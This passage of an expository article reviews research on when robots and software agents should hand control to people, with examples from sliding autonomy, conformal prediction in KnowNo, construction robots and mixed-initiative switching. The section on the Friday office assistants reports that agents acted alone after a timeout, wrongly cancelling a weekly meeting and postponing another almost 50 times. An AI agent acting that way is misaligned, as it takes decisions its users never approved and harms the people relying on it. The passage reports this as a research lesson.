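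The drop from 0.75 to 0.4 matters because a robot that assumed a 0.75 chance on every attempt would estimate 107.5 seconds for the second try and carry on, although the first failure suggests that this door is jammed. Sellner and colleagues found that a failure was a good predictor of further failures in their assembly task, so they keep separate records for attempts that follow no failures, one failure, two failures and so on. They also record the times of successes and failures separately, since failures often take much longer.

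Averages of past attempts predict a novice's time poorly because the novice is still getting faster. Suppose an operator's first three attempts took 400, 300 and 242 seconds. The mean is 314, but a logarithmic learning curve through those points predicts about 200 for the fourth. If the robot asks for help only when the predicted time is under 210 seconds, it would try again itself using the mean but ask using the curve. In Sellner and colleagues' work, logarithmic curves predicted operators' performance better than linear, exponential or quadratic ones. Once an operator levels off, generally after 15 to 20 attempts at a task, the system treats them as an expert and goes back to averages.

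The calculation also has to stop somewhere, because the records run out. Sellner and colleagues assume that any attempt beyond their data will succeed. Suppose that the operator no longer has to take over after two failures, and that nobody has ever seen the robot make a third attempt at a door. The third attempt then counts as a certain success in 60 seconds, and the second try appears to cost

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (100 + 60) = 120 seconds.

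This is better than the operator's 150, so the robot keeps trying, even though the figure depends on an attempt that has never happened. Sellner and colleagues argue that the effect is small with enough data, since robots rarely get that far down the tree, but in this example the robot would get there 15% of the time. If the robot could wedge itself in the doorway, it would be safer to assume that untested attempts fail.

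Sellner and colleagues admit three other weaknesses. An operator can't easily hand control back, because the system repeats its calculation, reaches the same answer and immediately returns the task to the operator. The system also records a failure for whoever gives up a task, and times the successor only from the handover. If the robot does nine-tenths of a job before calling, the system records a very quick success for the operator, and the robot will call too readily next time. Finally, the system ignores the operator's queue, so several robots may call the same person at once and then all wait. Adding the expected wait to the person's time would fix this. In the door example, a wait of just over a minute is enough to make a second try worthwhile.

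The robots also need a way to take control back from people, who rarely give it up voluntarily. The system counts an attempt as a failure if it takes longer than the average time plus an adjustable allowance for how much past times varied. It then compares the expected times again.

A more basic limitation is that the model counts only time. Every branch of the tree eventually ends in success, so the model leaves out permanent failures, such as the robot falling through a floor. As it stands, it is better suited to making a team fast than robust. Sellner and colleagues considered adding labour and repair costs but left this for later.

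### What if nobody answers?

The person may be busy on the radio or out of range, so a robot also needs a plan for when no one answers. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem with office software instead of robots in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002). Each member of their research group had a software assistant, called Friday, that decided such things as whether its user would make it to a meeting on time.

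The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers when to ask and when to act alone. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another followed a rule it had learned and delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

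Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. They write the five-minute rule as H(5)A, meaning the human has control for five minutes, then the agent decides. D stands for an action that delays the decision but has some drawback, such as postponing the meeting. HDA therefore means that the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, and finally decides alone. A search robot could delay a decision by searching another room first, and a drone could hover, though this would use some battery.

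The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person is likely to answer, and what waiting costs. For a strategy that gives the human control until time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + P(no answer by T) × (Q_A − W(T))

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected worth of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the rest of the expression covers cases where the agent has to decide.

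Scerri and colleagues show that in this model, an agent that was right to ask for help should never take control back if the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays constant. Suppose the operator's decision is worth 10 points and the robot's own is worth 5. Each second of waiting loses 0.05 points, and the operator is equally likely to answer in any second, with an average wait of a minute. The expected loss is 3 points, so asking is worth 7 and the robot should ask. If it has heard nothing after five minutes, the expected remaining wait is still one minute, so waiting is still worth more than acting. A time limit makes sense when each further second of delay does more harm than the last, or when silence makes an answer less likely. Both are common in a burned building, where fire may spread and a long silence may mean that the radio link has failed.

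Giving a person more time to reply helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, since someone who is about to reply doesn't need the extra time and someone who is unlikely to reply won't use it. No single strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues generated random teams on a computer, and in 70% of them the best strategy included more than one transfer of control.

Ten people used the improved assistants for about seven months in 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes. The users were the researchers' own group, and there was no comparison group, so the trial is better evidence that the method is workable than of how much it helps. The full planner was sometimes unnecessary. For choosing who would present at a research meeting, conditions varied so little that three lines of code closed the bidding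 at nearly the same time as the planner did.

A rescue team would have to collect its own figures for how quickly people answer. Friday's users took about five minutes on average at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. A team leader could use the same kind of constraint to stop a robot from entering a stairwell without permission.

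### Learning from past calls

A robot can also learn from experience which situations it handles badly. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023), a small wheeled robot had to drive through a partly closed door. Before each run, the system predicts the robot's chance of success from its starting position and sensor readings, giving most weight to past runs that began in similar situations. It then assigns the whole run to either the robot or a human driver. The robot learns from both the human's driving and its own attempts.

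In the experiments, a human demonstration takes 1 unit of human effort and a failure takes 5, because somebody has to rescue the robot. If the robot's chance of success is p, letting it try takes 5 × (1 − p) units on average, so it should ask unless p is at least 0.8. The system also adds an allowance for uncertainty to its estimate of p, which makes the robot more likely to try when the estimate is uncertain. Say the estimate is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the allowance is one standard deviation, the system treats p as 0.85 and lets the robot try. After more runs, the estimate might still be 0.6 but with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The system would then treat p as 0.65, and the robot would ask.

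Rigter and colleagues compared this with a simpler scheme that took all its demonstrations at the start. Across 400 runs with the real robot, each method used 142 demonstrations. The selective method's total was 442 units and the simple one's was 517, which implies 60 failures against 75. They made this comparison only once, so chance could account for much of the gap. They repeated it 15 times in simulation, where selective asking had a clearly lower total for pushing a block along a table. For driving through a gap, the best version of the simple scheme did slightly better. Choosing when to ask therefore seems to help mainly on tasks that take a long time to learn. In all these experiments, they assumed that the human driver never fails.

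Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, drop that assumption. Their system predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and how much human intervention is likely to help, so it tends not to call when the robot is stuck but the operator probably couldn't help. It learned this from 134 simulated missions, using a points system that rewarded newly explored ground and calls that led to progress. It lost a point if it called, nobody came and the robot managed anyway.

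Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored on its own. They also had to check the objects the robot reported finding, so they couldn't watch it all the time. Each person did three ten-minute missions: one with no alerts, one with learned alerts and one with alerts from a fixed rule. The rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground in ten seconds.

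| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with the learned alerts than with the fixed rule, and operators had fewer interruptions and a lower workload. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly. Because a robot may free itself without help, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the help caused the progress by replaying 40 situations in simulation with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. This is good evidence that the timing of calls for help matters, at least for inexperienced operators and one kind of exploration.

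### Asking when a language model is unsure

Instructions given to a robot in ordinary language can be ambiguous. A robot told to put the bowl in the microwave might find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a large language model. The model proposes four next actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.

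Language models can give high scores to wrong actions, so the raw scores are a poor guide to when a robot should ask for help. Ren and colleagues therefore use a statistical method called conformal prediction to calibrate the scores on 400 example situations in which the right action is known. For a target success rate of 85%, they rank the examples by the score that the model gave to the right action and take roughly the 341st highest score as the threshold. In a new situation, the robot shortlists every action that scores at least that much. If the shortlist has exactly one action, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

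As long as new situations resemble the examples, the right action will be on the shortlist at least 85% of the time, even if the model's scores are badly skewed. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes the benefit as limiting the risk of failure without having to verify each action. A poor model leads to longer shortlists and more questions. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. With GPT-3.5, a language model that favoured certain answer letters, its plans were just as good but it asked for help in 86% of trials. Both models are now old, and a robot using a current one should ask less often.

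The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were right. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses and that the person answers correctly. KnowNo can detect an ambiguous instruction but not a bowl about to slip out of the gripper.

In a long task, each action changes what the robot meets next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the statistical assumption behind KnowNo is less plausible in such sequences. Ren and colleagues handle this by calibrating on whole sequences, using the lowest score that a correct action receives in each. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed. Task success is closer to what an operator cares about, since a slightly uncertain action early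 on may cause the task to fail much later.

Vision-language-action models turn camera pictures and instructions directly into movements, so they don't produce a short list of actions to score. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used a small separate network to detect when a robot needed help, based on how uncertain such a model was about each piece of its motor commands. An expert had marked every step of 160 robot runs as needing help or not. The network classified 89% of steps correctly, compared with 48% for a conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score. Both methods detected about four-fifths of the steps that needed help, but two-thirds of the threshold's alarms were false, compared with a fifth of the network's.

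Marking every step is slow and partly subjective, so Karli and colleagues also trained a version using only labels of whether each run had succeeded. It rarely interrupted a successful run, but it caught fewer than a fifth of the steps that needed help. All the methods did worse when the objects and their positions changed. The study measured the timing of the alarms but did not test whether a person who answered them could have saved the task.

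### Failures the robot can't detect

Each of these methods depends on some sign of trouble, and misses failures that don't produce it.

| Method | What the robot needs to know about its failures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sellner and colleagues | When an attempt has failed, and how often that happens after earlier failures | An attempt wrongly recorded as a success |
| Scerri and colleagues | How likely its decision is to be wrong, and what a mistake would cost | A risky decision that it rates as safe |
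| Rigter and colleagues | Which past runs failed, and how they began | A hazard that appears only after the start |
| Jiang and colleagues | When it is no longer covering new ground | A room that it covers but searches badly |
| Ren and colleagues | When several actions look plausible | A correct plan that it carries out badly |
| Karli and colleagues | What uncertainty looked like before past failures | A mistake made with steady confidence |

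Probably none of these methods would make the robot ask for help after a silent failure, such as marking a room as searched while its camera pointed at a collapsed shelf. The robot is still covering ground, its next action is obvious, and it has recorded a success. Rigter and colleagues' system could learn from the mistake, but only after somebody had found the victim it missed and marked the run as a failure.

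Sellner and colleagues offer a partial remedy by splitting most tasks into acting and monitoring, either of which can go to a person. When a robot pushed a beam into a connector, the final clearance was about as small as the error in the camera measurements, so the software sometimes couldn't detect whether the beam was in. The robot could push while a person watched the video and judged when the beam was in. To find a lost visual marker, they reversed the roles, so the person pointed the camera and the software checked for the marker. However, a person who monitors has to keep watching instead of waiting to be called.

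## Does adding a person raise the success rate on the same task?

Researchers can test whether a person's help makes success more likely by running one task at several levels of autonomy and counting the successes. Two such experiments, published 20 years apart, had opposite results under ordinary conditions. Robots building a frame at Carnegie Mellon University succeeded more often when a person did more of the work, but a robot drilling into a wall in Hong Kong succeeded less often.

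### Building a square from beams

Sellner and colleagues designed their beam assembly task at Carnegie Mellon as a stand-in for construction in orbit. The connectors stood on casters and rolled away when pushed, roughly imitating parts floating in space. A crane held each connector still while a one-armed wheeled robot pushed in the beam. A third robot carried the cameras that the other two relied on. Each trial covered one side of the square and required fitting one beam into the connectors at its ends.

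The team ran the task in four ways:

- Full autonomy: the robots worked alone, with some built-in recovery actions.
- Robot-initiative control: the operator did another task with the screen switched off, and helped only after an audio cue from the robots.
- Mixed-initiative control: the robots could still ask for help, but the operator also watched throughout and could take over any step.
- Teleoperation: the operator did everything with a puck-shaped knob that could be pushed, pulled and twisted, using the picture from one camera and a computer drawing of the parts.

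The robots did 24 trials alone. Two operators then did 48 trials each, in random order: 16 under robot-initiative control, 20 under mixed-initiative control and 12 by teleoperation. Both operators were expert members of the project, because novices took too long to train.

The robots completed 75% of the sides on their own. The operators completed an average of 96% by teleoperation, and the two sliding modes generally fell in between. Teleoperation was slower, averaging 729 to 911 seconds depending on the operator, compared with 437 to 492 for the other modes. These averages exclude failed runs. Workload, measured with the NASA-TLX, was about twice as high in teleoperation as in the sliding modes.

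The two operators' results differed in ways the team had not predicted. Operator 1 succeeded no more often under robot-initiative control than the robots did alone, and was slightly slower when free to step in at any time than when waiting for a call, though the difference in speed was not statistically significant. Sellner and colleagues suspect the operator was overeager and took over steps that the robots did faster. Operator 2 had a high workload while on call, where the team had expected the lowest. Their model tends to call a skilled operator often because it predicts that person will be quick, and they think the constant interruptions frustrated Operator 2.

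The robots alone succeeded in 18 of 24 trials (75%), and a teleoperator succeeded in 23 of 24 (96%). With so few trials, this gap is uncertain. If the two modes were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. If the gap is real, it matters a great deal for a longer job such as finishing the whole square, which takes four successful sides in a row. If the sides are independent, the robots alone would finish the square 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and a teleoperator 85% of the time (0.96⁴).

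Two other papers from the same laboratory reported similar results, but they are not independent confirmation because the same group worked with a similar three-robot team. *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005) described two sliding modes that combined the reliability of teleoperation with the efficiency of autonomy. *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (Heger and Singh, 2006) came to much the same conclusion. It also used a Markov model, which treats the job as a series of states with a probability of moving from each to the next, to study how the team's performance depends on the abilities of the robots and the operator.

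The 96% may also overstate how well teleoperation would work for building things in orbit. The operators faced away from the robots so that they had to rely on the screen, but Sellner and colleagues do not mention adding a signal delay.

### Why one operator added nothing

When only the robots can start a handover, the person can rescue only the failures that the robots detect. Sellner and colleagues give this as the reason for Operator 1's result: few detectable failures occurred, so there was little to rescue. The earlier formula for noticing and repairing failures shows the effect. Rewritten for successes, and leaving out any harm the person does, it becomes

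success = p + (1 − p) × d × h

where p is now the robot's own success rate, d the share of its failures that it detects, and h the share of those that the person repairs.

As an illustration, take the robots' 75% and suppose that they detect half of their failures and that the operator repairs 90% of those. The success rate is then

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86.

If the robots detect only 10% of their failures, the success rate is 77%, and an operator who can repair 90% of the detected failures barely helps. To match teleoperation's 96% with the same operator, the robots would have to detect about 93% of their failures. That would be hard, because their software sometimes couldn't tell whether a beam was in its connector.

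Bad luck could also explain Operator 1's result. Over 16 trials, success rates of 75% and 86% differ by less than two successes, so a benefit of that size could easily go unnoticed.

A person who watches constantly can catch failures that the robots miss, which raises d. Sellner and colleagues therefore recommend constant watching whenever the robots can't detect most of their own failures. In the trials, the benefit seems to have been small. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* (Simmons, Singh and colleagues) describes the difference between watching and being on call as relatively slight, except that being on call produced a much lower workload. That summary fits Operator 1 better than Operator 2.

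By the same formula, a person can add little to a robot that already works well. If the robot succeeds 96% of the time, even perfect detection and repair would add only four percentage points. An operator would cancel that gain by spoiling one in 24 of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Drilling into a wall

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, tested a robot that was about that good. Their laboratory mock-up of work on the outside of tall buildings used a concrete plate as the wall and a two-armed robot, which had to drill a hole, place a bracket and fasten a screw. The team put the working plate for the parts behind the concrete, so the robot had to swing an arm right round to get from one side to the other.

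Ten novices who had never used virtual reality to control a robot operated this one. Each had 20 minutes to get used to it, plus three practice runs per task in the modes that needed an operator. In teleoperation, they wore a headset and moved the robot's arms with hand controllers. In the shared mode, the operator and the robot each did some of the steps. For drilling, the operator chose the target, brought the drill close and withdrew it at the end, while the robot finely aligned the drill and made the hole. The software could also blend the operator's and the robot's commands within a step, using preset weights, and the operator could override it by squeezing a grip button.

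The automatic mode ran a fixed script. The robot moved through preset waypoints, located the target and the wall's surface with a depth camera, lined up the tool and pushed. It could correct small errors in its position as it approached, but it couldn't make a new plan.

Each mode had 100 runs per task. These are the results in calm conditions, with the average time of successful runs in brackets:

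| Task | Teleoperation | Shared | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 53% (93 s) | 82% (39 s) | 96% (15 s) |
| Placing a bracket | 4% (199 s) | 81% (74 s) | 97% (41 s) |
| Fastening a screw | 3% (231 s) | 68% (110 s) | 93% (58 s) |

Adding a novice to the automatic robot lowered success on the bracket from 97% to 81%, though this shared control was still far better than the 4% novices achieved without the robot's help. Teleoperators struggled with the bracket mainly because they had to swing the arm round, which was difficult with awkward joints and poor views. In the shared mode, the robot did that part.

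A drilling run counted as a success if the bit made a measurable hole without jamming, triggering a safety stop or taking more than five minutes, even if the hole was in the wrong place. Successful holes drilled by teleoperation missed the mark by 36 millimetres on average and were 31 millimetres deep, against a target depth of 50. The shared mode missed by 23 millimetres and the automatic mode by 15, and both reached full depth. A stricter test would probably have lowered all three success rates, teleoperation's the most.

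The person also had a different role than in Carnegie Mellon's robot-initiative mode, where the operator was mostly a backup who could rescue a failing run. In Hong Kong's shared mode, somebody had to choose the target and move the drill on every run, so human mistakes could also spoil a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a novice does the human steps well enough 85% of the time and the robot does its own steps well enough 96% of the time. If neither can repair the other's mistakes, the pair succeeds in 0.85 × 0.96, or about 82%, of runs. This is lower than the robot's 96% because the person's errors add to the robot's.

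### The steps that the person takes

In a separate drilling test, Chen and colleagues gave the person one more step at a time. They kept each division of the work fixed and allowed less freedom to recover from errors than in the main experiment.

| Steps done by the person | Success | Tilt of the hole | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.8° | 15.0 s |
| Choosing the target | 92% | 2.5° | 18.3 s |
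| The above, plus bringing the drill close | 88% | 3.0° | 21.7 s |
| The above, plus fine alignment | 72% | 12.2° | 32.4 s |
| The above, plus drilling | 58% | 14.5° | 58.5 s |
| All five, including withdrawing the drill | 53% | 15.0° | 92.5 s |

Success fell whichever step a person took over, with the largest drops in fine alignment (16 percentage points) and drilling (14 points). When a person did the fine alignment, the holes were also about four times as crooked. Getting a drill square to a wall through a headset is hard, whereas the robot can fit a plane to thousands of depth measurements and turn the tool to match.

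The shared mode in the main experiment also gave the person three of the five steps, but the person withdrew the drill instead of aligning it. That mode succeeded 82% of the time with a tilt of 2.2 degrees, compared with 72% and 12.2 degrees here. The human share was 60% in both arrangements, so it is a poor predictor of how well a robot will drill. The main experiment also allowed more freedom to recover, which may explain part of the difference in success.

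The test added the steps in only one order, so it can't show how much each one would reduce performance by itself. It also took place in good light with a clear view, where a person's judgement could not help much.

### Bad light, blocked views and moving objects

Chen and colleagues then repeated the drilling task in eight difficult conditions, with 100 runs per mode in each. They dimmed the lights or made them change colour, covered part of the target area, dropped objects through the scene, let the robot's arm get in the way, and moved other objects around the workspace. The task, the scripted software and the division of steps stayed the same. In the shared mode, ten operators each did ten runs per condition.

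| Condition | Success, shared | Success, automatic | Position error, shared / automatic | Tilt, shared / automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 82% | 96% | 23.3 / 15.0 mm | 2.2° / 1.8° |
| Falling objects | 82% | 93% | 23.5 / 15.7 mm | 2.2° / 2.1° |
| 25% of view blocked | 81% | 91% | 23.6 / 15.8 mm | 2.3° / 2.2° |
| Dim light | 80% | 75% | 23.9 / 25.9 mm | 2.3° / 2.1° |
| Changing coloured light | 76% | 63% | 25.4 / 33.2 mm | 2.6° / 2.4° |
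| 50% of view blocked | 77% | 56% | 24.8 / 17.1 mm | 3.0° / 6.5° |
| Robot's own arm in the way | 75% | 47% | 26.0 / 30.9 mm | 3.2° / 7.6° |
| Other moving objects | 74% | 42% | 26.8 / 33.8 mm | 3.4° / 8.5° |
| 75% of view blocked | 73% | 33% | 25.5 / 18.0 mm | 3.4° / 11.2° |

The automatic mode did better than the shared mode in calm conditions, with falling objects, and with a quarter of the view blocked. A falling object leaves the view quickly, and the camera can still find the target around a small obstruction. In dim light, the shared mode led by five points, a gap small enough to be chance. It led by 13 points in coloured light and by 21 to 40 points in the four hardest conditions.

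The shared mode's success rate stayed between 73% and 82% across all conditions, while the automatic mode's ranged from 33% to 96%. The shared mode was therefore more robust by the definition used for rescue robots, even though it succeeded less often in calm conditions. The better choice for a builder depends on how often bad conditions occur. If the only alternative to calm is a view that is 75% blocked, the shared mode drills more holes overall when the view is blocked in more than about 26% of runs. The threshold is 40% for a half-blocked view and about 74% for dim light, so dim light alone is a poor reason to bring in an operator.

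Coloured light more than doubled the automatic mode's position error but hardly changed the tilt. Blocking the view instead increased the tilt error, with little effect on position. The robot finds its target by running a neural network on the camera image, and the coloured light probably misled the network about where the target was. It works out the wall's angle by fitting a plane to depth measurements, and the obstruction probably removed or corrupted points needed for the fit. An operator could compensate by recognising the target in strange light and correcting the drill's angle.

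The automatic mode remained much faster, at 15 to 19 seconds compared with 39 to 41, but these times cover only successful runs. In the worst condition, two out of three automatic runs produced no usable result, and the 17-second average excludes them.

Human judgement may not account for the whole advantage. Operators in the shared mode could retry a failed step, but the automatic mode could not adapt after it started. A script that noticed a poor camera reading, moved the camera and looked again might close some of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not record how often operators overrode the robot, so the study can't separate the effect of good judgement from that of a second attempt. They also did not repeat teleoperation in the difficult conditions, so the results don't show how well a person with full control would have coped.

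### Explaining the reversal

Several differences could explain why more human control went with more success at Carnegie Mellon and less in Hong Kong.

| | Carnegie Mellon | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Two experts from the project | Ten novices |
| Teleoperation interface | Hand-held knob, video and a drawing of the parts | VR headset and two hand controllers |
| Success of the robot alone | 75% | 96% for drilling in calm conditions |
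| Fit between conditions and software | Loose connectors, with clearances close to the measurement error | Targets and camera calibrated in advance |

The operators' skill must matter, though neither experiment compared experts with novices in the same mode. *SharedAssembly* (2025) provides some evidence from another assembly system. Novice and intermediate users with the robot's help performed about as well as experts using ordinary teleoperation, and the shared system had a 97.0% success rate on tasks requiring sub-millimetre precision. Help from the robot can therefore make up for a lack of practice. If Chen and colleagues had used experts, teleoperation would probably have done much better than 3% on the screws, and the shared mode would have had fewer human errors to compensate for.

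It isn't clear how much of the poor teleoperation was due to the headset, because Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a joystick or a knob. The Carnegie Mellon operators used a knob and a flat screen, but their task was also different. They didn't have to swing an arm around a wall and then coordinate it with another arm.

There is better evidence that the fit between the conditions and the software matters. In the Hong Kong drilling tests, blocking half the view reversed the ranking, even though the robot, software, interface and division of steps stayed the same. The Carnegie Mellon robots faced a milder version of the same problem in every trial, because their cameras were barely accurate enough for the job even when nothing unusual happened.

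Whether adding a person helps is closely connected to how well the automation works, which varies with conditions. The same drilling script succeeded in 96% of calm runs and 33% of runs with most of the view blocked. *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023) studied reliability more directly by comparing two modes of remote manipulation. In the shared mode, people made the large movements and the robot made the precise ones. The supervisory mode gave the robot more of the work. More autonomy worked better when it was reliable, but the type and frequency of the robot's errors changed both performance and workload, which agrees with the pattern in Hong Kong.

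In both experiments, dividing the work between operator and robot made the operator's job much easier than teleoperation. Chen and colleagues measured workload as the unweighted average of the six NASA-TLX scales. For drilling, it fell from 61.7 in teleoperation to 32.9 in the shared mode, and all six scales improved. This is close to the halving at Carnegie Mellon, although the operators, robots and tasks had little in common. These workload results do not show that shared control succeeds more often than a robot working alone.

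The success rates themselves are less safe to apply to other robots. Results from two insiders who knew what their team expected are weak evidence of how a trained rescue crew would do. The Hong Kong study has many more runs, but 100 runs by ten people are less informative than one run each by 100 people, because a clumsy operator contributes ten poor results. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their results without making claims about operators in general.

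Their automatic mode also represents only one kind of autonomy. Its target detector was trained on examples, but people wrote its movements and the rules for moving from one step to the next. A robot that had learned the whole task from data might work under coloured light if its training included enough of it, but might fail in some other condition that the script handles easily. The point at which adding a person becomes worthwhile would then change.

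Operators can also help robots improve. *SharedAssembly* describes a system built partly to collect examples for training robots, and Chen and colleagues plan to use operators' interventions as corrections for a robot to learn from. An operator who lowers the success rate in easy conditions could still be useful if the recorded corrections teach the robot what to do when its view is blocked.

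## Should both the person and the robot be able to take control?

An operator who steps in only when the robot asks for help can't rescue it from failures it doesn't detect. An operator who may step in at any time can interfere needlessly, as one of the Carnegie Mellon operators seems to have done. Under mixed-initiative control, the person and the system may each take over from the other. This could help an operator who is distracted or struggling, but it could also lead to conflict over who should drive, with each repeatedly taking control from the other.

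### A test for mixed initiative

Researchers have often used the term "mixed-initiative" for systems in which only the person can step in. Jiang and Arkin's *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (2015) proposed a stricter test. An initiative is any element of a mission, from steering the robot to setting its goals, and it is mixed only when the person and the robot are each "authorized to intervene and seize control of it". Human-initiative control, in which only the person may change the level of autonomy, and robot-initiative control, in which only the system may, both fail this test. Half of the 16 systems in the paper's survey also failed. MAPGEN, the planning software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, failed because its user triggered every planning operation.

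Suppose the operator is steering the search robot down a corridor and stops to answer a radio call from the fire chief. Under human-initiative control, the robot stands still until the operator presses a button to let it drive itself. Under robot-initiative control, the system detects the standstill and starts driving, but an operator who then spots a hand under the rubble can't take back control. Under mixed-initiative control, the system can start driving and the operator can stop it.

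Jiang and Arkin classify systems along three dimensions:

- Span: which phases of the mission both sides may seize. The phases are goal setting, planning and execution, so a system can share none, one, two or all three.
- Reasoning: how the system picks its moment. A reactive system responds directly to a trigger such as a sensor reading, a deliberative one weighs the costs and benefits of stepping in, and a hybrid does both.
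- Handoff: how the two sides coordinate the change. They may do so explicitly, with warnings or agreed procedures, or implicitly, by anticipating each other. They may also vary the method with the situation, or not coordinate at all.

Seven of the eight systems that passed the test shared only one phase, usually execution, and most of them took control without any coordination. The test is easy to pass in one respect, because briefly overriding the joystick to avoid a wall counts as seizing control of the robot's motion. Switching all of the driving between the person and the robot is a bigger step, which a group at the University of Birmingham has studied in a series of experiments.

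### The Birmingham switcher

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) built a switcher that can change a small wheeled robot between two modes. In teleoperation, the operator steers with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks on a map and the robot drives to that point. The operator can also change modes by pressing a button.

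The switcher judges the driving by comparing the robot's speed with an ideal. A separate navigation planner, called the expert, continually works out how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The expert has a map of the building but ignores sensor noise and any obstacle that isn't on the map, so its speed is an upper limit on what the robot could achieve. The error at each moment is

e = expert's speed − robot's speed

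Robots often slow down briefly for good reasons, so the switcher smooths the error with a moving average that gives the newest reading a weight of 6%:

E(new) = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E(old)

It then applies three rules:

1. If the smoothed error is small or medium, keep the current mode.
2. If the error is large and the robot isn't reversing, change modes.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current mode.

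The third rule exists because a reversing robot is probably backing out of trouble.

The rules are fuzzy, so an error can be partly medium and partly large. An error of 0.07 metres per second counts as medium to degree 0.67 and large to degree 0.25, so the first rule takes precedence. The second rule takes precedence above about 0.074, and at 0.08 the error no longer counts as medium at all. If a robot that has been keeping up suddenly stops, its raw error jumps to 0.1, the maximum that its limited acceleration allows. The smoothed error passes the 0.074 threshold after 22 updates, or about two seconds if the software updates ten times a second.

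Chiou and colleagues derived the 6% weight and the boundary for a large error by replaying recordings of operators who had switched modes themselves. They searched for the values that best reproduced the timing of those switches, with a penalty for each switch that no operator had made. Their first version used a simple threshold, but it switched so often in a pilot test that they replaced it with the fuzzy rules.

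The switcher changes to whichever mode isn't in use, without estimating whether the person or the robot would drive better. It relies on the other driver being able to fix the problem, the operator accepting the change, and the goal on the map still being the one the operator wants.

### The simulated course

Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, noise in the laser scanner disrupted autonomous driving. In another, the operator had to say whether the two three-dimensional objects on each of ten cards were identical or mirror images. Operators were told to put the cards first and drive only if their workload allowed. It therefore made sense for the operator to steer by hand through the noise and let the robot drive during the cards.

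Each person did one run with mixed initiative and one with robot initiative. In the robot-initiative run, they could steer or set goals but couldn't change modes. Chiou and colleagues compared both runs with the same people's results from an earlier human-initiative experiment in the same arena.

| | Human-initiative | Robot-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (s) | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
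| Time for a set of cards (s) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Mode switches per run | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

The mixed mode was the fastest, and workload was lower in both modes that used the switcher. Workload was lowest when operators couldn't change modes, probably because they had one less decision to make. Collisions were rare and did not differ significantly between modes.

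However, the switcher made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the mixed mode, and it made none for four of the 16 people. Each of its switches would have had to save about 34 seconds to explain the 44-second difference between the mixed and human-initiative modes. That is possible, because a set of cards took about that long and a robot left in teleoperation would stand still the whole time. The switcher may also have helped even when it made no switches, because operators who knew about it could safely ignore the robot. One participant said of an ignored robot that "at least it will do something meaningful".

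Practice is a simpler explanation, because the participants had used the human-initiative mode seven months earlier and already knew the course and the cards when they tried the other two modes. Chiou and colleagues brought back the same people to remove differences between individuals, and they acknowledge that learning may have affected the results.

The comparison between mixed and robot initiative is more reliable, because participants used both modes in a rotated order. The mixed mode was 18 seconds faster. The two modes differ only in whether the person can switch control, so the result supports giving the person that ability. It can't show whether an operator who can already switch control benefits from the robot being able to do so too.

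### A real building

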